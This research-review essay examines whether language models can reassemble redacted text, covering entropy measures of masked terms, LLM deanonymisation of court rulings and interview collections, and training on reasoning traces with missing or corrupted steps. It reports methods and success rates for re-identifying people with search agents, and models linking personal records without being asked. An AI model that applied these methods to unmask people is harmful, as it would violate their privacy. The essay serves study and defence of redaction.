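# Can Partially Redacted Hazardous Reasoning Be Reassembled by Capable Models?

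## What redaction removes and what it leaves behind

Redaction means removing chosen parts of a text. Courts and governments have long redacted documents before releasing them. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now redact some of the text they use to train language models, and researchers redact model outputs before publishing them. They aim to keep what is useful, such as the way an expert works through a problem, and cut the name, step or method that could help someone do serious harm. Whether this works depends on whether the passage can be reassembled, which means restoring the missing parts from the remaining text, background knowledge or both. A capable model may be good at this, but that doesn't show that a restored passage would give anyone a dangerous ability they lacked.

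Deleting every text near a dangerous subject would leave less to restore but also discard much ordinary science. Rathi and Radford explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that developers want a model that helps with biology research but not with making biological weapons. Developers are interested in cutting the text itself because safeguards added after training, such as teaching a model to refuse, leave the knowledge inside the model, and users can often get it out with a cleverly worded request or some further training.

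### How a language model learns from text

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows more probable. This lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to each correct token, averaged over the text. If the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 1/4, the loss on that token is log2(4), or 2 bits. Raising the probability to 1/2 lowers the loss to 1 bit.

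Masking a word therefore removes only the lesson at that word. Language is also redundant, so a reader can infer a lot about a missing word from the words around it. Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated this redundancy in English by having people predict the next letter of a passage from the letters before it and their ordinary knowledge of the language. A language model makes the same kind of prediction with far more background knowledge.

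The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train models in stages. In pre-training, they use billions or trillions of examples to give a model a broad base of information. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set. Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, the written intermediate steps between a question and its answer. The report includes a trace for a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, which lists a pencil, a candle and coffee beans as possible answers before choosing coffee beans. Developers can use such traces for distillation, in which they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Some researchers have produced highly capable students from as few as 1,000 examples. Because even a small collection of traces can be valuable for training, developers would rather trim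 them than discard them.

A user can also supply a text in the prompt when using the model, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and prompting to an open-book one.

Whether a text is in a model's prompt or its training data matters for reassembly, because the model may draw a conclusion from the text in one setting and miss it in the other. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on invented celebrities, always giving the name before the description, then tested whether it could pick out the name when given the description. It scored close to zero. With the same sentences in its prompt, it scored almost perfectly. The model was Gemini 1.5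 Flash, which is now old, and prompting does not always work better. Ghosh and colleagues taught 18 small open models artificial languages and found that fine-tuning worked better than prompting on new strings from the language taught, with no difference on other languages. Larger models learned better from the prompt, but size made no such difference to fine-tuning.

Inferences made in one setting can also be used in the other. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write down what followed from the sentences in its prompt, and adding those inferences to the training set closed most of the gap between the two settings. Someone with a redacted text could similarly put it in a model's prompt, have the model fill in the missing parts, and then train on the result.

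### Four kinds of removal

The simplest redaction replaces the name of a substance, organism or actor with a blank and leaves the rest of the passage intact. Any description of the missing item therefore remains as a clue to it. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, follows roughly this approach. Its printed examples omit concrete materials, procedural details and ways around safeguards, but keep enough structure to show how each model failed.

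Deleting a step from a procedure or an argument leaves what comes before and after it. Someone who knows the state on both sides of the gap has a problem with a known start and finish. Redaction can also rewrite sensitive material instead of deleting it. *GUARD* (2026), a method for making reasoning models forget unwanted material, used a language model to rewrite unsafe traces so that they kept their public context, lost their operational details and ended in a refusal. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) rewrote the work logs of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, to protect trade secrets. One model listed the formulas, thresholds and checks worth protecting, people removed duplicates, and another model replaced the listed items with vaguer descriptions. The rewritten logs kept over 90 per cent of the evidence an auditor would want, but also 29.4 per cent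 of the listed items.

Filtering removes whole documents on a subject, or every token on it, before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a pipeline of rules and trained classifiers that searches a training set for documents on a biological-threat proxy, a less harmful stand-in for the dangerous subject. Developers of biological models filter sequences in a similar way. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

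Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, found that their models lost less knowledge of neighbouring biology when they filtered individual tokens than when they filtered whole documents. They filtered tokens in two ways: leaving the token visible as context but not training the model to predict it, or replacing it with a placeholder so that the model never received it. Filtering leaves the rest of the training data, including stray passages on the filtered subject in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English pages, for example. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) opens with the question of whether a model could infer a censored fact from hints scattered across other documents, even after every explicit statement of it has been removed.

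Withholding a method is different again, because the result is public. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. But a competent rival now knows that this kind of search can succeed, and does not need to reconstruct the companies' methods, because any working method will do. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

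### Guessing, knowing and being able

Suppose someone blacks out the proving time in a bread recipe and a language model fills in "four hours". A model will nearly always have a guess, but confirming it requires another copy of the recipe or a loaf that rises. Baking the bread also requires flour, an oven and some feel for dough. An experienced baker could have made the loaf without the missing figure, so the restored recipe gives that baker no uplift, meaning no increase in what a person or model can do beyond what they could do without the material.

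People often confuse these outcomes, partly because language models sound equally sure of good and bad guesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models inventing citations and facts, and users trusting wrong answers because they are fluent and confident. In some cases, no amount of skill can show whether a guess is right. For example, if each letter of a five-letter word is shifted by its own random amount, the result could stand for HOUSE, PLANT or any other five-letter word, so nothing in the enciphered text can confirm a model's answer of "HOUSE", even if it is right.

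The work of Xu and colleagues shows that recovered content and usable ability can come apart in measurement too. They let AI agents learn from the released logs and scored two things: how much of the protected information turned up in the agents' notes, and how much better the agents then did on the tasks. The second score takes an agent's gain over working with no help and divides it by the gain from having the original private instructions:

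transfer = (score with logs − score with no help) / (score with private instructions − score with no help)

In one comparison, an agent wrote itself instructions from the logs. It scored 72.1 per cent on the steps of the tasks with no help and 81.4 per cent with the private instructions. With logs that a model had rewritten in a general way, without a list of what to protect, it scored 76.9 per cent, a transfer of 51.6 per cent of the gain from the private instructions. With logs rewritten using the list, it scored 68.7 per cent, which was worse than with no help. The share of protected information recovered differed much less, at 27.6 per cent from the generally rewritten logs and 20.4 per cent from those rewritten with the list. When the agent instead looked up similar logs as it worked, it recovered 15.7 per cent of the protected information from the generally rewritten ones, but the transfer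 was only 2.2 per cent. The number of items recovered is therefore a poor guide to uplift, which depends on which items they are and whether the agent can use them. The comparison used 75 automatically marked tasks, though, and an agent that can run a program and see whether it passes has an easier job than anyone whose work has to succeed outside a computer.

### Measuring what is left to guess

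A simple measure of how well a masked name is protected is the uncertainty left about it once the context is known. If k equally likely candidates remain, the uncertainty is log2(k) bits. Each bit is one yes-or-no question that halves the list, so eight candidates take three questions. *Generalised Entropies and Metric-Invariant Optimal Countermeasures for Information Leakage under Symmetric Constraints* (2018) calls this quantity by its usual name, Hartley entropy. The information a clue reveals is the drop in bits, or log2(candidates before / candidates after). *Measuring Information Leakage in Non-stochastic Brute-Force Guessing* (2020) interprets this drop as the saving in an attacker's work.

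Often a guesser cannot ask questions that halve the list of candidates and has to test them one at a time. The right one is equally likely to be in any of the k positions, so the average number of tries is (1 + 2 + … + k)/k = (k + 1)/2. This is the simplest case of a formula that *Guessing and Entropy* (Massey, 1994) applies to a codebreaker who has narrowed down the possible keys and must try the rest in turn.

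Suppose a travel letter has the name of a city masked, and a list of 1,000 cities includes every national capital and 80 cities in South America. Thirteen of those 80 are capitals, counting both La Paz and Sucre for Bolivia, and four of the thirteen are above 2,500 metres: Bogotá, La Paz, Quito and Sucre.

| What the letter reveals | Candidates | Bits left | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but that it is a city on the list | 1,000 | 9.97 | 500.5 |
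| It is in South America | 80 | 6.32 | 40.5 |
| It is a national capital | 13 | 3.70 | 7 |
| It lies above 2,500 metres | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

No clue names the city, but together the clues reveal about eight of the ten bits, leaving four candidates. The protection offered by the last two bits depends on whether the reader can test a guess. A reader who can't has a one in four chance of being right and no way of finding out. Suppose the letter also mentions a hailstorm on a given date, and public weather records show hail in only one of the four cities that day. If each record takes a minute to look up, the reader would find and confirm the answer in two and a half minutes on average. A computer that could test one city per second would find it among the original 1,000 in a little over eight minutes on average, without using the other clues. If each test took a month of work, testing even four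 candidates would take two and a half months on average. Protection therefore depends on both the number of candidates and the effort each test takes, and an easy test removes most of the protection that a short list still offers.

Candidates are seldom equally likely. If the letter mentions commuting by cable car, La Paz might have a probability of 0.7 and the other cities 0.1 each. A guesser who starts with La Paz then needs 1.6 tries on average. The uncertainty left after the clues, H, is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over the candidates, where p is each candidate's probability. Here it is 1.36 bits. Rioul (2021), in *Variations on a Theme by Massey*, proved that the average number of guesses always exceeds 2^H/e + 1/2, where e is about 2.718. Massey showed that there is no useful upper bound. If one candidate has a probability of 0.999 and a million others share the remaining 0.001, the uncertainty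 is only 0.03 bits, but the average number of tries is about 501 because the rare failures take so long. That is almost the same average as for 1,000 equally likely cities, although here the first guess is right 999 times in 1,000. Because the average alone can make a worthless redaction look strong, it should be reported with the probability that the first guess is right.

The measure suits masked names best. A deleted step or withheld method rarely comes from a list anyone could write out, and several different steps might work equally well. Even for names, k depends on the reader as much as on the text. Someone who does not know the altitudes of South American capitals still has 13 candidates, while a geographer has four. A redactor's count therefore applies only to a particular reader, and a later model with more background knowledge can shorten the list even if the letter stays the same.

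## Recovering a removed name from the surrounding text

The masked city in the travel letter was one of 1,000. A masked person is one of about eight billion, which leaves about 33 bits of uncertainty, but everyday facts about people quickly reduce that uncertainty. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) define a direct identifier as information that points to one person alone, such as a name, phone number or home address. A quasi-identifier, such as a nationality, job or date of birth, fits many people but can single someone out when combined with other quasi-identifiers.

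Suppose a postal district has 10,000 residents, aged up to 80. About 29,200 possible birth dates and two sexes give 58,400 combinations. If every combination were equally likely, each resident would have about an 84 per cent chance of being the only person in the district with theirs. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that postcode, sex and date of birth uniquely identify about 87 per cent of Americans.

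Most masking software relies on named-entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations. Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization*, point out that this method handles implicit identifiers poorly. A sentence about someone's role, project and years of service may fit only one person even if it contains no names. The blog post *A.I. helps re-identify anonymized data* (2026) describes a case in which two American judicial bodies withheld a censured judge's name but left enough clues for someone to work it out with AI's help.

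### Filling in the blanks

Charpentier and Lison built a system that tries to reverse the masking. A search program picks the 100 most relevant documents from a database of background material, and a second program picks the passages most likely to help with a particular blank. A language model reads those passages along with the words around the blank and writes a guess. The system inserts the guess into the text and moves on to the next blank.

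They tested the system on 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and 298 clinical notes about 85 invented patients. Software had masked the names in the biographies and notes, while people had masked both direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers in the rulings.

Each test ran with four levels of background knowledge. At the first level, the model had only the masked text. The second added general background: the rest of Wikipedia for the biographies, structured patient records for the notes, and legal summaries and reports for the rulings. The background for the rulings also included three articles that a model had written about each test case, which is more specific than "general" suggests. The third level added the unmasked originals of the other documents, and the fourth added the original of the target document. The table shows the share of blanks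 that the smaller of two models restored exactly.

| Background available | Wikipedia biographies | Human rights rulings | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 0.8% | 18.3% |
| General | 7.6% | 11.3% | 18.9% |
| General, plus the other originals | 9.6% | 14.3% | 42.3% |
| All of these, plus the target's original | 80.1% | 66.0% | 90.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that the system can recover as many as 80 per cent of masked passages. That figure is for the Wikipedia biographies when the database contains the original biography, and recovery was higher for the clinical notes at the same level. With the original available, the task is closer to finding a copy than to inferring the masked text. The figure is a reasonable worst case for a document that has leaked or that someone has published elsewhere. For a redactor who holds the only copy, the first two rows are more relevant.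 Even those rates may be too high for the biographies and rulings, because both are public and may have been in the models' pre-training data.

Direct identifiers, such as names, were the hardest to restore. With general background knowledge, the small model restored 12.1 per cent of quasi-identifiers in the rulings but only 0.8 per cent of direct identifiers. A larger model, with 12 billion weights, restored 11.0 per cent of quasi-identifiers and 5.7 per cent of direct identifiers. About 48 per cent of the words in the larger model's guesses at quasi-identifiers appeared in the original, so it was often partly right. Charpentier and Lison conclude that most quasi-identifiers are recoverable even with modest background knowledge, but their own figures fall short of that.

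Filling the blanks also did little to reveal whom a document was about. Another model ranked the 127 possible names for each ruling. With the blanks in place, the right name was among its top ten for 28.3 per cent of rulings, against 7.9 per cent by chance. After the small model had filled the blanks using general background, this rose only to 31.5 per cent, so most of the advantage over chance came from the unmasked text. When the database contained the original rulings, the figure was 61.4 per cent. The clinical notes had 85 candidates, and the right patient was in the top ten for 57.0 per cent of notes before any filling, though Charpentier and Lison suspect that the artificial notes accidentally contained clues to the patients' identities.

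### From Swiss courts to web search

An earlier study, *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), had more reassuring results. It tested language models on 7,673 anonymised rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Only the court knows the names, and it agreed to check plausible guesses. The models identified one person. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, was tested only on the 50 rulings where other models had produced the most sensible guesses, and it responded that the person was not in the text.

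The researchers had also identified the subjects of seven rulings by hand from press reports. The models could name none of these people unaided. When a search tool supplied passages from a collection with roughly 100 relevant news articles per case, GPT-4 identified five of the seven, one of them by full name. It also did well on Wikipedia biographies, where its five guesses included at least part of the right name 71 per cent of the time. The models' training data contained a great deal about the people in Wikipedia but very little about most Swiss litigants.

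In their survey, Deußer and colleagues summarise the Swiss result as a low risk for well-anonymised cases. That was fair for models that could not look anything up, but Nyffenegger and colleagues warned that the risk would grow as models gained search tools.

Better reasoning alone has improved recovery only a little. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), Charpentier and Lison returned to the human rights rulings with two versions of a small Qwen model, one that answers directly and one that writes a reasoning trace first. With general background, reasoning raised the best result from a single pass through the blanks from 12.1 to 14.5 per cent. The gain was much larger when the originals were available, from 44.7 to 55.0 per cent, though the reasoning version took about 25 times as long.

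Web search lets a model find that evidence. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, 125 of them with scientists, after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used ordinary models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran an agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. They judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the rest. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, confirmed six identities in the same collection. Their agent mostly worked from technical detail. A description of someone's methods pointed to a narrow field with few papers, and the person's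 role in the project pointed to one of the authors.

These researchers chose interviews that looked promising, so their success rates are not typical of the collection. When Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. Ko and colleagues also gave their agent 30 masked chatbot conversations from their own research group and could confirm only one identification. For most of the others, the agent could only narrow the search to a broad group of people.

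Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure which of the interview matches are right. Wen and Li therefore generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people whose names they knew. They tested 15 combinations of model and settings, and the best five named 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of the people. These people were easier to find than most because they had all introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum with links to their own web pages. Without search, three models with downloadable weights named 15 to 28 per cent from what they had learned in training. With search, the main obstacle was finding the right page, since the models picked the person's name 91.2 per cent of the time once it appeared in the results.

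The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to which names were correct. Across the six strongest set-ups with search, 18 to 45 per cent of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those marked as high-confidence. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong guesses by keeping only the high-confidence names, without knowing any of the answers.

Search is also cheap. Lermen and colleagues spent between one and four dollars per profile on an agent that tried to identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. These users had publicly linked to their LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed the links for the test, so people who try to stay hidden would be harder to find.

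Some models link records about the same person even when nobody asks them to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and a harmless question about the data. Claude 4.5 worked out which records matched in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 in 0 to 25 per cent.

### What better anonymisation costs

Wen and Li compared defences on 143 of their artificial interviews, each already solved by at least one of 12 set-ups. Masking named entities changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters. It lowered the average success rate from 75.1 to 62.0 per cent, but at least one set-up still succeeded on 85.3 per cent of the interviews. Wen and Li then trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find the passages that had revealed people's identities. Removing those passages changed 2.64 per cent of the characters and lowered the average success rate to 35.1 per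 cent.

Replacing true details with plausible false ones did about as well, at 34.2 per cent. Several reasoning models detected the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors and still gave the right answer. False details can also lead a model to name an innocent person.

Telling the models to protect privacy lowered the average most, to 21.6 per cent, but in 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its searches. An attacker running a downloaded model can also leave the instruction out.

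Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, measured what else a text loses when identifying clues are removed. They took 53 real interviews from the Anthropic collection that a model using search had traced to a person or a small group, and rewrote them in several ways. In their own method, AURA, a model with web search first lists the details in an interview that could identify its subject. Another model then rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details, which shows which passages need to change. AURA generates several replacements for just those passages and selects a version that reveals little and keeps as much useful content as possible.

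The researchers measured usefulness by pairing facts about each interviewee with facts about what that person said, then counting how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover. The middle column shows the range across three attacking models.

| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking named entities | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
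| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

The AURA versions of the interviews lost mainly facts about the interviewee and kept 96 to 98 per cent of the facts about what people said. A researcher interested only in opinions would therefore lose little, but one studying how opinions vary between professions would lose more. Loosening the random replacement recovered up to 59.3 per cent of the pairs but made four to ten interviews identifiable again.

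Masking can also make a text less useful to a model. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), by Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, tested five older models on the same questions with and without names. Scores on school science and common-sense questions typically fell by less than five percentage points without names, but scores on questions that required combining facts from several supplied documents fell by 22 to 47 points. Scores on a test of common misconceptions held steady or improved, perhaps because the names had been prompting false associations. In the tests that compared masking styles, numbered placeholders that stayed the same throughout a text worked much better than a uniform black bar. Such placeholders keep an argument readable, but they also show an attacker which clues belong to the same person or thing.

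Maier and colleagues are more optimistic about masking. In *The Text Beside the Image* (2026), they test 15 detection programs and report that pseudonymising clinical text has become "very safe" if a hospital combines enough of them. This is compatible with the interview results, because a hospital visit seldom leaves a public record to search for, whereas a scientist's account of a project may closely match a published paper.

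### How far masked people resemble masked technical terms

These privacy studies score whether a model restored some words or named a person, and none measures hazardous uplift. They can still help predict whether a model could restore a named agent, meaning the substance, organism or actor whose name a redactor removed, as long as the differences between people and technical terms are clear.

The obvious difference is that there are billions of people, while only a handful of terms may make sense in a technical passage. Lermen and colleagues tested how much the number of candidates matters by matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 90 per cent of its answers were right, the system found 68.3 per cent of the people when there were 1,000 accounts to choose from and 55.2 per cent when there were 89,000. The amount of shared detail had a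 much larger effect. When they matched Reddit users by the films they had discussed, the system found 3.1 per cent of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48.1 per cent of those with ten or more. A short list of candidates makes a masked term easier to recover, but a detailed description may matter more.

Technical writing often supplies both. Suppose a chemistry textbook masks the name of an element but says it is a metal that melts at just under 30 °C and sits directly below aluminium in the periodic table. Of the 118 known elements, only gallium fits. A model would probably know this without searching, and any periodic table would confirm it. Reference works list the properties of a well-known substance in one place, whereas people leave scattered records that a searcher has to find and connect.

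A removed term, like a removed person's name, is easier to recover if it is well known. An element that appears in every textbook is comparable to a person with a Wikipedia biography. A laboratory's code name for an unpublished compound is more like the name of a Swiss litigant or a private phone number, because the surrounding text doesn't determine it. A model might still infer the kind of compound, much as Charpentier and Lison's system recovered places and dates more readily than names.

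The two cases also differ in how exact a guess must be to succeed. Naming the right person is itself the breach of privacy, and naming a similar person is a failure. With a technical term, an inexact answer may be good enough. If a cake recipe masks the type of sugar, a cook who can't tell whether it was caster or granulated can use either. A test that counts only exact matches would treat a wrong guess as a failure, even though the cook could still bake the cake.

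## Training on reasoning with values, steps or whole traces missing

Unlike a masked name, a redacted reasoning trace can be a risk even if no one can restore what is missing, because a student model may learn something useful from the rest. Anyone who redacts traces before releasing them therefore has to consider both whether a model could work out the missing parts and whether a student would need them. Researchers have tested both, mostly with mathematics problems, which a program can mark automatically.

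### Random digits and deleted steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 traces in which an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had correctly solved a mathematics problem. For each experiment they altered the traces in a different way, fine-tuned a fresh copy of a student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on them, and averaged its scores on four sets of new problems. The student averaged 54.2 per cent before fine-tuning and 66.3 per cent after fine-tuning on intact traces. The paper's main results give the first figure as 56.7 per cent, but the four scores listed beside it average 54.2.

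In one series of experiments, the researchers replaced some or all of the digits in the traces with random ones. The student averaged 64.2 per cent with half the digits randomised and 62.0 per cent with 70 per cent randomised. With every digit randomised, it averaged 2.7 per cent, far worse than before any training.

The frequency of correct digits may explain this sudden collapse. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so with 70 per cent of digits randomised, the right digit still appears 30 + 7 = 37 per cent of the time. Each of the nine wrong digits appears 7 per cent of the time. A three-digit number has only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving intact, so most calculations are wrong, but a student that learns these frequencies will still rate the right digit as the most probable. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common, and the student can't learn from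 the traces which is right. Similarly, if a redactor replaces a sensitive value with random ones, a student can still learn the true value if it appears in enough other traces.

Other local damage to the traces also did little harm. A student trained only on traces that reached wrong answers averaged 63.1 per cent, and one trained on traces with all sentences containing words such as "wait" or "but" removed averaged 63.0 per cent.

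Damage to the order and completeness of the traces was more serious. Each trace had a long stretch of thinking followed by a tidy worked solution. Another model divided the thinking into steps wherever the reasoning changed direction, for example to check a result or try another approach. Li and colleagues then deleted some of the steps, shuffled them or replaced them with steps from other traces, but left the worked solutions intact. The table shows the student's average score by the share of steps altered.

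| Change to the steps | 33% altered | 67% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Replaced with steps from other traces | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Deleting two-thirds of the steps eliminated the accuracy gain from training. The student still wrote like a reasoning model, producing nine times as much text as before training and using words like "wait" 45 times as often. Deleting every step left only the worked solutions, and training on those made the student slightly worse than before training.

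Deleting steps also shortened the student's answers, which could have lowered its scores without any loss of logic. But replacing steps kept the traces about as long as before, and scores fell at least as far once most of the steps had changed. Shuffling kept every step but still removed most of the benefit. Students trained on shuffled traces began over 92 per cent of their answers with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

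Small differences between these averages mean little. One of the four tests has only 30 questions, so a single question can move the average by 0.8 points. Deleting a fifth of the "wait" sentences also happened to do more harm than deleting all of them. The losses of 13 and 17 points from deleting most or all of the steps are too large to attribute to chance.

### A general skill and a particular fact

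These students' scores fell only slightly when values were altered and much more when steps were missing, but the tests measured general skill at mathematics, not whether the students could recover a digit or step that the researchers had removed. Suppose a set of traces works out the heights of 4,000 church towers from the lengths of their shadows, and someone alters most of the measurements. A student could still learn the method without learning how tall any of those towers is, so a good score on new towers would not show that it could recover the original measurements.

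The deleted steps were also not wholly missing, because the worked solution at the end of each trace would often have repeated the important calculations. The deletions therefore mainly removed false starts, checks and changes of approach. A redactor trying to remove a dangerous step would instead cut it wherever it appears and keep the checking and backtracking around it. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that what remains could still be good training material.

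Their other experiments suggest that the traces mostly drew out an ability the student already had. Fine-tuning worked about as well when it adjusted fewer than 5 per cent of the weights. On a set of olympiad problems, the fine-tuned students did about as well with one attempt as the original models with the best of 2 to 16. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model that solved fewer than a tenth of these problems even with eight attempts, gained little from training. A redacted trace may therefore help a capable student use its knowledge more reliably while adding few new facts. Only uplift tests in a dangerous subject can measure whether this gives anyone a dangerous ability.

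### Finding a gap and filling it

*Mind the Gap* (2025) directly tests the recovery of missing steps. It starts from the observation that human experts often skip steps that seem obvious to them. In one example, the problem is to find how many throws of a pair of eight-sided dice guarantee a repeated total. The written solution gives the range of totals, 2 to 16, followed immediately by the answer, 15 + 1 = 16 throws. The reader has to work out that there are 15 possible totals, so 15 throws could all be different, but the sixteenth must repeat one of them.

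The paper treats a solution as a chain of steps and defines a gap as any pair of neighbouring steps where the move from one to the next is not both explicit and logically sound. Filling the gap means writing one or more new steps between them so that each step follows explicitly and soundly from the one before, including where the new steps meet the original ones.

The researchers deleted steps from a collection of solutions, briefly trained Llama-3.1-8B on them, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It scored 67.6 per cent after training on the original solutions, 62.8 per cent with one step missing from each, 60.4 per cent with two missing and 39.8 per cent with three. With only the last step left, it scored 13.7 per cent. The score with three steps missing varied between 27 and 48 per cent over the second half of training, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the downward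 trend agrees with Li and colleagues' results, and the drop may have been steeper here because the training data included no intact solutions to make up for the missing steps.

The researchers then built CoT-Bridge, a seven-billion-parameter model, to find gaps in reasoning and write the missing steps. They trained it on 588,000 mathematics solutions, leaving about a fifth complete so that it would learn to recognise when nothing was missing, and removing one to three steps from the rest. On solutions held back for testing, 78.0 per cent of the gaps it reported were real, and it found 78.4 per cent of the real gaps. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model about ten times larger, scored about 34 per cent on both measures without special training.

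CoT-Bridge also has an overall score of 76.15 per cent, which measures how closely its text resembles the original steps, not the share of steps it restored correctly. Each gap it missed counts as zero. Dividing 76.15 by 78.4 gives an average similarity of about 0.97 out of 1 for the gaps it found. The same calculation gives about 0.88 for a small general model that found only 12 per cent of the gaps, so even a mediocre step can get a high score. A step with one wrong number may also read almost exactly like the right one.

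A more useful check used another model, trained to grade mathematical reasoning. It placed 83.5 per cent of the steps that CoT-Bridge added to one large collection of solutions in its top band, and 2.1 per cent in its lowest. The grading model can make mistakes too, and *Mind the Gap* acknowledges that some of the added steps may be wrong.

Filling the gaps with CoT-Bridge raised the student models' average scores on six tests by 1.35 to 5.87 points. The researchers ran it over two published collections of solutions and trained two small models on each. The largest gain took Llama-3.1-8B from 43.87 to 49.74 per cent. In one comparison, adding steps where CoT-Bridge had found gaps raised the average by 3.39 points, while adding them at random places raised it by 0.64. Using the larger general model to fill the gaps raised Llama's average by 4.54 points with one collection but lowered it by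 1.98 with the other, so that model could already do much of what CoT-Bridge does, but not reliably.

These results suggest that deleting a step or two from a mathematical argument is a risky way to keep models from reconstructing it, especially since current models are much better at mathematics than the ones in this study. Larger gaps are harder to fill, and the researchers avoided removing, say, four steps out of six because filling such a gap is more like solving the problem from scratch.

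Missing steps are also unusually easy to fill in mathematics, because the lines on either side often leave few sensible routes between them and anyone can check the result on paper. Suppose a pottery guide jumps from shaping a bowl to glazing it. A language model could probably fill in the first firing that usually comes between, but the rest of the guide may not determine the right temperature for that clay. Redactors are usually more concerned about details like the temperature, which someone had to discover by trial and error. However, redactors often leave a visible mark where they have cut something, so a model does not have to find the gap, a task at which CoT-Bridge failed more than a fifth of the time.

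### Whether a trace has to make sense

If a student can learn from traces with mostly wrong digits, it might also learn from traces unrelated to the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and a correct path.

The records came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. It gives each cell of the maze a score f = g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal. A cell five moves from the start, three rows and four columns from the goal, scores 5 + 3 + 4 = 12. A\* always explores the cell with the lowest score next. Because A\* follows fixed rules, a program can check whether a model's trace is a valid search of the maze the model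 was asked to solve.

The researchers then replaced each maze's search trace with one from a different maze, while keeping its own correct path. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0 per cent of new mazes. Adding correct traces to the training data raised this to 79.9 per cent, and adding swapped traces raised it to 83.3 per cent, even though the model trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace. With a second type of maze, the figures were 56.2 per cent for correct traces and 89.1 per cent for swapped ones.

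Swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the swapped share approached 100 per cent. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace's consistency matters more than its meaning. They report largely similar results after fine-tuning a pre-trained model with eight billion parameters.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, September 2026) limits this conclusion. Two of the same researchers, Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati, took part in the study, which trained small models on artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others. One problem asks for the number of organs in a salt marsh, which depends on how many manatees live there and how many organs each has. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, and a model that always answers 0 is right about 15 per cent of the time.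 The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and were then tested on longer ones.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
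| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

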